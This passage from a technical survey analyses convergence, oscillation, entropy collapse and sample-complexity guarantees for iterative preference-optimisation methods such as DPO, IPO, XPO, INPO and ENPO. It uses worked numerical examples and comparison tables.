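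A likely example comes from He and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds using a ranking model that tends to score longer responses higher. Plain iterative DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 17.1% to 30.0%, and the momentum version raised it to 31.7%. Average response length grew from 1,676 characters to 2,736 with plain iterative DPO and 2,950 with the momentum version. The average MT-Bench score for plain iterative DPO fell from 7.64 to 7.43.

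Replacing the reference helps when the starting model rarely gives good answers. If the model produces A only 1% of the time, a fixed reference at $\beta=1$ leaves A at 3.9%, while replacing the reference raises it to 14% after two rounds and 72% after four. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) recommends replacing the reference when coverage is weak but not absent. If A's starting probability is zero, it stays zero.

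*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives another reason to update the reference. A new reference resets the implicit reward to zero, which restores the gradient that DPO loses when a preferred response is very unlikely under a fixed reference.

### Refreshing the reference part of the way

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse the whole range between these two designs. Their model has one prompt and $n$ possible responses, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of the population that prefers response $i$ to response $j$. They do not assume Bradley-Terry preferences, and each round uses the exact shares. Three settings control the rounds:

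- The refresh $\alpha$ is 0 for a fixed reference and 1 for a reference replaced each round. In between, the reference is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$.
- The on-policy share $\lambda$ is the fraction of sampled responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed distribution, so the sampler is $\mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{off}}$.
- The step size $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, $1/\beta$.

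Most of the analysis concerns IPO, whose exact solution has a simple formula. IPO scores a response by its average win rate against the sampler's responses, so one round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big).$$

In the sky example, A's average win rate is 0.3 higher than B's whatever the sampler does. Against A the two responses win 50% and 20% of the votes, and against B they win 80% and 50%. The log-odds of A relative to the base reference therefore follow $L_{t+1}=\alpha L_t+0.3\,\eta$ and settle at $0.3\,\eta/(1-\alpha)$ for any $\alpha$ below 1. For DPO and iREPO the same calculation applies with $\log 4$ in place of 0.3. A partial refresh thus has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1-\alpha$. With $\beta=1$:

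| Refresh $\alpha$ | Final probability of A with IPO | With DPO or iREPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.9 | 93.1% | above 99.99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With more than two responses, the sampler can change which one IPO ranks first. Suppose C beats both A and B with 51% of the vote, and A beats B with 99%. With uniform sampling, A's average win rate is 66% and C's is 51%, so IPO favours A although a majority prefers C to A. IPO ranks C first only if B makes up less than about 2% of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampler avoids this problem for all preferences.

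### Cyclic preferences

Preferences can form a cycle when people weigh several qualities. For example, one answer may be more accurate than a second, the second shorter than a third, and the third friendlier than the first. Chen and colleagues study the symmetric case, where response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each winning a share $\tfrac12+a$ of comparisons. The base reference and the fixed sampler are uniform.

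By symmetry, the uniform policy reproduces itself. To find out whether the rounds return to it after a small disturbance, one can replace the update by its linear approximation there. A round then multiplies the deviation by $\alpha$ and adds a component at right angles of relative size $a\eta\lambda/\sqrt3$. The deviation rotates, and its length changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}}.$$

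If the factor exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from uniform and keeps oscillating. With a fully replaced reference ($\alpha=1$) and any on-policy sampling, this happens for every positive step size.

The convergence theorem covers any preferences. The rounds settle on a single policy from every starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1,$$

where one half is subtracted from every entry of $P$ and the norm is the largest factor by which the resulting matrix can stretch a vector. For the three-response cycle the norm is $\sqrt3\,a$.

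For $a=0.4$ (where each winning response gets 90% of the vote), $\alpha=0.5$ and full on-policy sampling, the theorem guarantees convergence for $\eta$ below about 1.44, and instability sets in above 3.75. Between these values, the linear approximation implies that policies close to the uniform policy return to it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that distant ones do.

Starting from probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, seven rounds with $\eta=1$ bring every response within 0.2 percentage points of a third. With $\eta=5$ the swings grow instead:

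| Rounds completed | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| 9 | 14% | 67% | 19% |
| 11 | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| 13 | 12% | 16% | 72% |

The sampler mostly produces the current favourite, so training on the votes raises the probability of whichever response beats it. That response then becomes the new favourite.

A fixed reference does not prevent this. Setting $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ in the instability conditions of Chen and colleagues gives the thresholds for IPO and DPO below. The iREPO row follows from the same calculation, because with a flexible policy its squared loss scores each response by its average log-odds against the sampler's responses. The rounds oscillate when $\beta$ is lower than:

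| Method | 90% majorities in the cycle | 55% majorities |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| DPO | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| iREPO | 1.27 | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues report that standard implementations use values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and iREPO's experiments used 0.001. With $\beta$ this small, even a mild cycle would prevent DPO or iREPO from settling if each round trained to the exact minimum, and Assumption 4.3 would then fail in every round.

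Real training runs stop each round before reaching the exact solution, which helps the policy settle. For example, with 55% majorities and $\beta=0.1$, DPO oscillates if each round goes all the way to the exact solution, but settles if each round moves the log-probabilities only 80% of the way there from the current policy. Mixing on-policy and fixed data also weakens the rotation, since it lowers $\lambda$.

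The convergence theorem is too conservative to guide the training of a language model. If nothing more is known about the preferences, it requires $\alpha+\eta\lambda(n-1)/4<1$. With 1,001 possible responses, a fixed reference and full on-policy sampling, $\beta$ would have to exceed 250. The theorem imposes this condition even when preferences are consistent, although in the sky example the rounds settle for every step size as long as $\alpha<1$. *Equilibrium methods*, which treat preferences as a game between policies, handle cycles differently.

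### Entropy collapse

Consistent preferences can lead to a policy with almost no variety. Chen and colleagues measure variety by entropy, $-\sum_i\pi(i)\log\pi(i)$, which is zero when the policy always gives the same response. Their theorem assumes strictly strongly transitive preferences, which means the responses can be ranked so that two conditions hold. The majority for a higher response over a lower one is at least as large as for any pair between them, and each response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. All Bradley-Terry preferences with distinct scores meet both conditions.

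For $\alpha=1$, the theorem states that the policy converges to always giving the top response, and that entropy eventually falls in every round. For $\alpha<1$, every response keeps a positive probability, but the top response eventually has a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\eta\lambda\delta/(2(1-\alpha))\big)-1}.$$

The constant $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest difference in average win rate between neighbours in the order, where win rates are measured against the fixed part of the sampler.

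This bound is loose. With three responses of rewards 0, 1 and 2, uniform fixed distributions and $\lambda=0.5$, it guarantees the top response 90% of the probability only when $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ is at least 94, but iterating the update shows that about 11 is enough. The theorem gives no bound for full on-policy sampling ($\lambda=1$) because of the factor $1-\lambda$, but the policy still concentrates on the top response. At $\eta/(1-\alpha)=11$, that response ends with 89% of the probability for $\lambda=0$ and 91% for $\lambda=1$.

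In this example, the step size and the refresh cause the collapse, and the on-policy share $\lambda$ has little effect. $\lambda$ looks more important in the theorem because the proof multiplies by it one time too many, which makes the lower bound weaker but still valid. Chen and colleagues also list on-policy sampling as a cause of collapse, but in their simulations a larger $\lambda$ slightly raised the final entropy.

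### Simulations and trained models

These simulations use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers built 7,497 four-response preference matrices from prompts with at least four responses. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and applied the logistic function to the difference in scores. They kept only the 118 cyclic matrices and the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They then iterated the update formula 3,000 times on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy.

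On the cyclic matrices, a larger refresh or step size increased the average size of the oscillations. On the strongly transitive matrices, increasing either one lowered the final entropy, often almost to zero. For DPO, the step size and the on-policy share had a large effect on the oscillations, while the refresh had little. The main patterns also appeared in example matrices estimated from five simulated votes per pair.

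These runs used no language model, so they confirm the arithmetic on realistic score differences but not how a trained network behaves. The 118 cycles also don't show how often real preferences are cyclic, because they arose from the researchers judging different pairs by different attributes. A panel that weighed all five attributes on every pair would probably produce fewer cycles.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran cycles of DPO in which the latest model's responses were always preferred to the initial model's. When each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, the traits grew stronger, in some runs until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, they mostly did not grow. The one exception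 used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

The formulas above don't explain this, although it matches the contrast between a replaced and a fixed reference. The labels favoured whatever the latest model wrote, so the preferences changed every cycle. With exact fits at $\beta=0.1$, the trait's log-ratio to the initial model would grow tenfold per cycle with restarts and elevenfold without them. The restarts probably helped because a short training run can move a model only a limited distance from its starting point.

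The models also didn't lose variety immediately. Roe and colleagues measured how widely the models spread probability over possible continuations, and this spread at first increased as the traits grew. It fell in the runs where the text became incoherent.

### What a fixed reference and Bradley-Terry preferences rule out

For DPO and iREPO with exact preferences, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a sampler that can produce every response, the cases are:

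| Preferences | Fixed reference | Reference replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Settles on the KL-regularised optimum after one round | Concentrates on the best-scored response |
| Symmetric three-response cycle | Oscillates if $\beta$ is small | Oscillates for every $\beta$ |

The top left case is safe because scores that match every pair remain the best fit under any sampler. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse for DPO, that preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model if the solution is the same for every sampler. IPO is not safe in this way, because its average win rates depend on the sampler even under Bradley-Terry preferences. But when preferences are strongly transitive, IPO always gives better responses a larger boost over the reference, so the favourite cannot change from round to round if the reference is uniform.

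A fixed reference doesn't guarantee variety either, since the KL-regularised optimum is concentrated when $\beta$ is small. But the developer controls this concentration through $\beta$, and further rounds don't increase it.

With a finite number of votes, even the safe case settles only approximately. When $\beta$ is as small as in iREPO's experiments, tiny differences between the scores estimated in successive rounds change the relative probabilities of responses by large factors, so the policies can keep changing long after their predicted votes have settled. iREPO can still return a good policy, because it keeps the policy with the best validation result, but Lemma 4.4 does not apply to that policy.

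## What do guarantees for other iterative methods measure?

The performance-gap bound of Le and colleagues limits the average error in predicted votes. Theorems about other iterative methods bound the value lost during training, the advantage an opponent could gain over the policy, or the policy's confidence in its own answers. A policy can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on another, even though the rates in the theorems often look alike.

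### Regret

Regret is the value lost by using the learned policies in place of the best one. Over $T$ rounds it adds up to

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

If this total grows like $\sqrt T$, the average loss per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. At least one round's policy has a loss no larger than this average, but the developer still has to find that round, usually with validation data.

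*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) proves such a bound for the KL-regularised objective with a fixed reference. It assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In each round, the algorithm fits the weights to all votes so far by maximum likelihood and sets the main policy to the exact optimum for the fitted reward. A second policy, the "enhancer", supplies the other response in each pair. The algorithm chooses the enhancer only to make the comparison informative, picking the policy whose features differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain direction, given the votes so far.

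The proof uses the enhancer to bound the value that the main policy loses. This loss is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between the main policy and the best policy, which is at most the error in the weights times the uncertainty of the feature difference. The best policy is unknown, but the enhancer is the policy whose feature difference from the main policy is most uncertain, so its uncertainty is at least as large as the best policy's. Votes on the enhancer's responses then reduce that uncertainty. With $d$ features, the uncertainty can be large in only about $d$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, because each such round helps determine the weights along another direction.

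With batches of $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where the constant $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards, about $d\log d$ rounds are enough for one of the main policies to come within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. This takes on the order of $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons in total. With one comparison per round, the regret is of order $(d/\gamma)\sqrt T$.

The bound contains no coverage coefficient for the starting policy, whereas the on-policy DPO of Kim and colleagues needs batches that grow with that coefficient. But the developer has to solve two hard problems exactly: finding the most uncertain policy, for which there is no formula with neural networks, and producing the optimum for the fitted reward. For the second, Xiong and colleagues consider rejection sampling, which draws responses from the starting model and keeps each with a probability that depends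 on its reward. If a typical response scores 1 below the best and $\beta=0.1$, the method keeps about one draw in 22,000. Passing through ten intermediate policies raises the share to about 40% per step.

### A bonus for exploration

Plain online DPO has no enhancer and samples from its current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail when $\beta$ is small. For any $\beta$ below about 0.18, there is a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy from the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. At $\beta=0.01$, that is 134,000 rounds of one comparison each. The same argument covers offline DPO and iterative DPO with large batches.

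For example, suppose response A scores 1, response B scores 0, and $\beta=0.05$. The reference policy produces A with probability $e^{-10}$, or about once in 22,000 attempts. The best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{1/0.05}=e^{20}$, so it produces A 99.995% of the time. Its value is 0.5, while the reference policy's is almost zero. A developer who samples pairs from the reference policy would see A about once in 11,000 pairs. If $\beta$ were 0.02 and the reference probability $e^{-25}$, the loss in value would be the same, but A would appear about once in 36 billion pairs.

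Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round compares a response from the current policy with a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and the next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\;+\;\text{DPO loss on all comparisons so far}.$$

The first term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically gives, leaving more for other responses. Xie and colleagues derive it from optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable assumptions that the data allows. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy's implicit reward equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the highest value attainable on the prompt. For a given reward, a lower probability on $\tilde y$ therefore corresponds to a higher attainable value. The bonus favours policies whose implicit rewards allow for responses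 much better than the usual ones.

In the example, comparisons of B with B give no information about A. The DPO loss is the same for a policy that implies a score of 0 for A and one that implies a score of 1. The first has $\log\pi(B)\approx0$ and the second has $\log\pi(B)=-10$, so the bonus selects the second, which produces A almost every time. Annotators then compare A with B. If A is good, the policy is already close to the best one, and if A is bad, their votes correct the mistake.

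After $T$ comparisons, the best of XPO's policies satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and no policy's log-ratio to the reference exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest probability ratio between any policy in the class and the best possible sampling distribution. The developer doesn't need to know this distribution. With two responses, sampling both equally often gives a coefficient of at most 2, however rarely the reference policy produces one of them. Halving the loss takes about four times as many comparisons, and the number needed no longer grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

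The theorem still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and requires the best policy to be in the class. It also requires the new loss to be minimised exactly, although this loss is not convex even for policies with known linear features. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, so part of the difficulty moves from data collection to computation. The bound also contains $\log|\Pi|$, which was about $10^9$ for an adapter of the size used with iREPO.

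### Why the bounds grow with the range of rewards

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's bound and the constant $\gamma$ in the bound of Xiong and colleagues come from the flatness of the logistic curve for one-sided pairs, like the factor $e^{4\beta R}$ in the theorem of Kim and colleagues. Converting an error in predicted votes into an error in scores can multiply it by up to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the slope of the curve at the largest score difference $B$:

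| Largest score difference $B$ | Slope $\gamma$ | Factor $1/\gamma^2$ in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 490 million |

Large differences are common when a question has one correct answer, because nearly everyone prefers the correct response. Xie and colleagues describe the exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and present in all earlier guarantees of this kind.

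Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that an algorithm can avoid this scaling by choosing better responses to compare against. Suppose a weak response scores 0 and two good ones score 9 and 10. The good ones beat the weak one 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. In 100,000 comparisons with the weak response, the 9 would lose about 12 times and the 10 about 5 times, so even this many comparisons barely separate them. When the two are compared directly, the 10 wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough. XPO draws one response of every pair from the reference policy, so it keeps making the uninformative comparison with a weak response.

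The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about $R_{\max}$ stages. Each stage fixes a sampler that supplies the second response and trains a policy to win against it. That policy becomes the sampler for the next stage. The exploration bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against the sampler instead of a high predicted value.

A lemma links win rates back to rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best response and $y'$ the sampler's response. If $y$ scores at most 1 more than $y'$, then

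$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[p^*(y^*\succ y')-p^*(y\succ y')\big].$$

The conversion factor is now linear in $R_{\max}$, but it applies only when the sampler is nearly as good as the policy it trains. If the sampler is poor, the best policy beats it almost every time. Training brings the new policy's win rate against the sampler close to that of the best policy, so the new policy must score higher than the sampler by some constant amount. After about $R_{\max}$ such improvements, the sampler is good enough for the lemma to apply.

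The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest expected reward is then of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the class of candidate reward functions. The corresponding factor for XPO is $e^{4R_{\max}}$, after squaring. At $R_{\max}=10$ these are $10^7$ and about $2\times10^{17}$.

This theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, that $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$, and that the preference probabilities themselves are linear in $d$ features. Since the logistic function isn't linear, $d$ may be much larger than the number of features that describe the rewards. The final loss excludes the KL penalty, although the best policy must have limited divergence from the reference.

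Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a simplified bonus. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.2% to 36.1% with iterative DPO, 38.2% with XPO and 40.1% with SE-POPO. When the training reward model judged responses to held-out prompts, the win rates were much closer, at 72.4%, 73.0% and 73.3%. In a separate test of the choice of opponent, iterative DPO reached a 91.2% win rate over the starting model when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

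### The duality gap

When preferences form a cycle, no response is best and there is no true reward, so regret as defined above has no meaning. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the reward with a game between two policies. Each tries to produce responses that annotators prefer to the other's, and each pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

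$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=p^*(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximises $J$ and the second minimises it. The game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, called the Nash policy. Against it, no opponent can do better than one half. The duality gap of a policy $\pi$ measures how far it is from this position:

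$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi)-\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi,\pi_2)=2\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi)-1.$$

The second equality holds because swapping the players turns $J$ into $1-J$. A gap of 0.1 means that no opponent scores above 0.55 after penalties.

This example ignores the penalties and uses the cycle in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with 90% of the vote. A policy that always gives response 1 loses 90% of the time to one that always gives response 3, so its gap is 0.8. A policy that gives the three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% loses at most 54% of the time, so its gap is 0.08. The uniform policy has a gap of zero. Most annotators would prefer another response to whichever one it gives, but an opposing policy can't win more than half the time because its choice can't depend on which response the uniform policy gives.

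A policy with zero gap can still have nonzero regret, even when Bradley-Terry holds. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, the Nash policy produces A 47% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised reward. The policies differ because A's advantage is 0.3 in the game, which uses win probability, and 1.39 in the reward, which uses log-odds. The Nash policy falls 0.14 short of the maximum regularised reward, and the untrained policy falls 0.23 short.

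Ye and colleagues learn the Nash policy with a method much like that of Xiong and colleagues. Maximum likelihood fits a preference function to all votes so far, the main policy is the Nash policy for that function, and an enhancer plays the opponent about which the votes leave the most doubt. The theorem assumes a finite class that contains the true preference function, along with a solver that finds the Nash policy for any function in the class. After $T$ rounds with

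$$m=\frac{18\,T\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons each, some round's policy has a duality gap of at most $2\varepsilon$. Here $\mathcal P$ is the class of preference functions. $T$ must be at least twice the eluder coefficient, which limits how often new comparisons can surprise a model that fits all the earlier ones.

Unusually, the constant is explicit. If the eluder coefficient is 10, the class has a million functions and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons each. The offline version needs no new comparisons, but its data must cover the Nash policy paired with every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets do. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two models from the same family, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B.

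### Learning by self-play

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid both the preference model and the solver. Their method, INPO, lets the current policy play against itself. Let $p^*(y\succ\pi_t)$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to a random response from the current policy. With step size $s$, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\beta s}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta s}\;e^{\,s\,p^*(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

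This is an IPO update with on-policy sampling and a partly refreshed reference, where the refresh is $\alpha=1-\beta s$. A small step keeps most of the current policy and gives the latest votes little weight, which prevents the oscillations that cyclic preferences would otherwise cause. With 90% majorities and $\beta=0.1$, a small deviation from the uniform policy grows by a factor of 2.3 per round when $s=10$, which corresponds to a fixed reference, and shrinks by 7% per round when $s=1$.

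INPO has two convergence theorems. If log-ratios to the reference never exceed $B$, the average of all policies up to round $T$ has a duality gap of order $\max(B\beta,1)/\sqrt T$. The last policy converges as well, if the steps shrink over time:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\;\le\;\frac{32\,\max(B\beta,1)^2}{\beta^2\,(T+1)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the Nash policy. The second result is more practical, since nobody wants to store and mix a long series of language models.

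However, both theorems assume that every update uses exact win rates, which would require unlimited votes. Their bounds depend on the number of updates and don't show how many comparisons are needed. The constants are also large. At $\beta=0.1$, the second bound is at least 800 after three updates, even though the starting policy's divergence cannot exceed $1/\beta=10$. Bringing the bound below 0.1 takes about 32,000 updates.

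In practice, three iterations of INPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while iterative DPO with the same preference model as annotator reached 28.5%. The convergence theorems cannot explain this improvement, because they are vacuous at three updates.

### When self-play misses the winning response

Once INPO has to learn from sampled votes, it inherits the weakness of online DPO. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that there is a game in which INPO, with $n$ pairs in each of $T$ rounds, makes no useful progress as long as

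$$4n(T+1)\;\le\;\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the duality gap then stays above a positive constant in every round, and regret grows in proportion to $T$. For $\delta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$, the condition allows about 900 million pairs.

A game with two responses makes the result plausible. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the vote, $\beta=0.01$, and the reference policy produces A with probability $e^{-20}$, or once in 485 million attempts. An opponent who always plays A wins 90% of the time and incurs a penalty of $0.01\times20=0.2$, for a score of 0.7. The reference policy therefore has a duality gap of 0.4. INPO compares its own responses with each other, so it would almost certainly compare only B with B. Exact updates would raise A's probability in every round, but updates based on sampled votes cannot do so if A never appears.

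The counterexample satisfies all the assumptions that Nan and colleagues later use for their repair, so it does not depend on a failure of realizability. Their realizability assumption is new. Proofs about such updates usually require the policy class to contain the ideal update of every policy in it. A finite class can rarely meet this requirement, because the updates usually approach the Nash policy without reaching it, producing infinitely many different policies. The relaxed version requires the class to contain the Nash policy and the ideal update of each policy whose KL divergence from the Nash policy exceeds a small tolerance. For the regret bound over $T$ rounds, the tolerance must be of order $1/T$, so longer training still needs a richer class.

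The repaired algorithm, ENPO, adds an explorer policy. After each update, it selects as the explorer a policy whose responses could still expose a large disagreement between the new policy and another policy in the class, relative to how tightly the existing pairs limit that disagreement. The next round pairs the explorer's responses with those of an earlier policy. ENPO also adds a loss term that raises the probability of the current policy's own recent responses. This term has the opposite sign to XPO's bonus and keeps each update close to the previous policy, while the explorer provides the exploration.

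ENPO's regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, with a factor that is polynomial rather than exponential in $1/\beta$. The average regret, which controls the duality gap, therefore falls like $1/\sqrt T$, but each round needs more votes than the last. In round $t$ the algorithm re-estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy, which takes about $t^3$ votes. A hundred rounds need about 26 million votes. The total over $T$ rounds grows like $T^4/4$, so halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many votes. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch size.

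The total duality gap of a variant called BENPO grows only as $\log T$, again without the exponential factor. BENPO is less simple than INPO because it needs a solver for the Nash policy and a class of preference functions that contains the true one.

The experiments used a lighter version, DENPO, which replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations with several step sizes. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, averaged over three runs:

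| Step size, relative to the default | INPO (%) | DENPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 47.9 |

The untrained model scored 28.6%. DENPO tolerates large steps far better, but the difference is about 2 points when each method uses its best setting. The stabilising term could account for much of this difference, since the comparison does not separate its effect from that of exploration. INPO's default setting used $\beta=0.0025$, for which the proposition would allow failure even with more than $10^{41}$ pairs, yet training on 20,000 prompts per iteration raised the win rate by 17 points. The worst case evidently does not apply to a model that already produces good responses fairly often.

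### Confidence without annotators

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse training without annotators. In self-rewarding methods, a model judges its own responses and trains on the verdicts. Their theory uses a simplified judge, in which the reward of a response is the log-probability that the current policy gives it:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x).$$

Each round samples $n$ pairs, computes each pair's difference in this reward, and fits the implicit reward difference to it with a squared loss. The loss has the same form as iREPO's, but the targets come from the model itself and the latest policy becomes the next reference.

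With exact fits and $\beta=1$, each round squares every response's probability and rescales the results to add to one. In the sky example, 80% of annotators reject the incorrect response B, but the starting model gives it 60% and the correct response A 40%. A's probability falls to 31% after one round, 16% after two and 4% after three, which leaves B with 96%.

The theorems measure this kind of certainty. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the response that the policy itself considers most likely. The "policy condition number" is

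$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

which equals 1 when the policy always gives its favourite response. In the example it falls from 1.67 to 1.04 in three rounds.

The first theorem concerns a single round. Failure on a prompt means that the trained policy gives its own top response a probability of at most one half. Above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always finds the top response, while below it this procedure can go wrong. For any self-rewarding algorithm with $n$ samples, there is a problem in which the share of failed prompts is at least of order

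$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

up to logarithms. One round therefore cannot rescue a sufficiently unsure model. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, then $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000, already more than the 15,000 prompts in a round of iREPO.

For repeated rounds, Fu and colleagues prove that the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and that the starting model's influence, through $\kappa_0$, fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Each round makes the policy more certain of its top response, so the next round's samples contain that response more often.

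Besides realizability, the analysis uses two constants defined over the whole of training. One is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its top response on any prompt. The other is the smallest log-ratio between the top response and the runner-up, which must stay above zero. Nobody can know either constant before training, because both depend on the policies that training produces. The first constant also covers the starting model. The inverse of this constant is at least $\kappa_0$, so the constant is small when the starting model is unsure.

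This guarantee concerns the probability a model assigns to its own most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, and doesn't involve human preference. It guarantees quality only if the most likely answer is usually a good one. That assumption may be reasonable for some reasoning tasks, where Fu and colleagues cite evidence that log-probability rewards can outperform trained reward models.

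### The guarantees side by side

In this table, $T$ is the number of rounds and $N$ the total number of comparisons. The rates omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Main assumptions kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| iREPO, Le and colleagues | Average error in predicted votes | Exact fit to the panels' votes; bounded log-odds | $1/\sqrt h+\sqrt{C/m}$ for $m$ pairs with $h$ annotators each |
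| On-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues | Distance from the best policy's parameters | Bradley-Terry; known linear features; large enough batches | Exponential in $T$, down to a floor of order $1/\sqrt n$ for batches of $n$ |
| Online method with enhancer, Xiong and colleagues | KL-regularised value lost | Bradley-Terry; linear reward; exact search for the most uncertain policy | $d/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ |
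| XPO, Xie and colleagues | KL-regularised value lost | Bradley-Terry; best policy in the class; exact minimum of a non-convex loss | $e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/N}$ |
| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | Expected reward lost | Bradley-Terry; true reward in the class; linear preference probabilities | $\sqrt{d\,R_{\max}^7/N}$ |
| Nash learning with enhancer, Ye and colleagues | Duality gap | True preference function in the class; exact Nash solver | $1/\sqrt N$, times the eluder coefficient |
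| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | Duality gap of the average policy; KL divergence of the last policy | Exact win rates; bounded log-ratios | $1/\sqrt T$; $1/T$ |
| ENPO, Nan and colleagues | Average regret in the preference game | Ideal updates in the class except near the Nash policy; exact search for the explorer | $1/\sqrt T$, with about $t^3$ votes in round $t$ |
| BENPO, Nan and colleagues | Average duality gap | True preference function in the class; exact Nash solver | $1/T$ |
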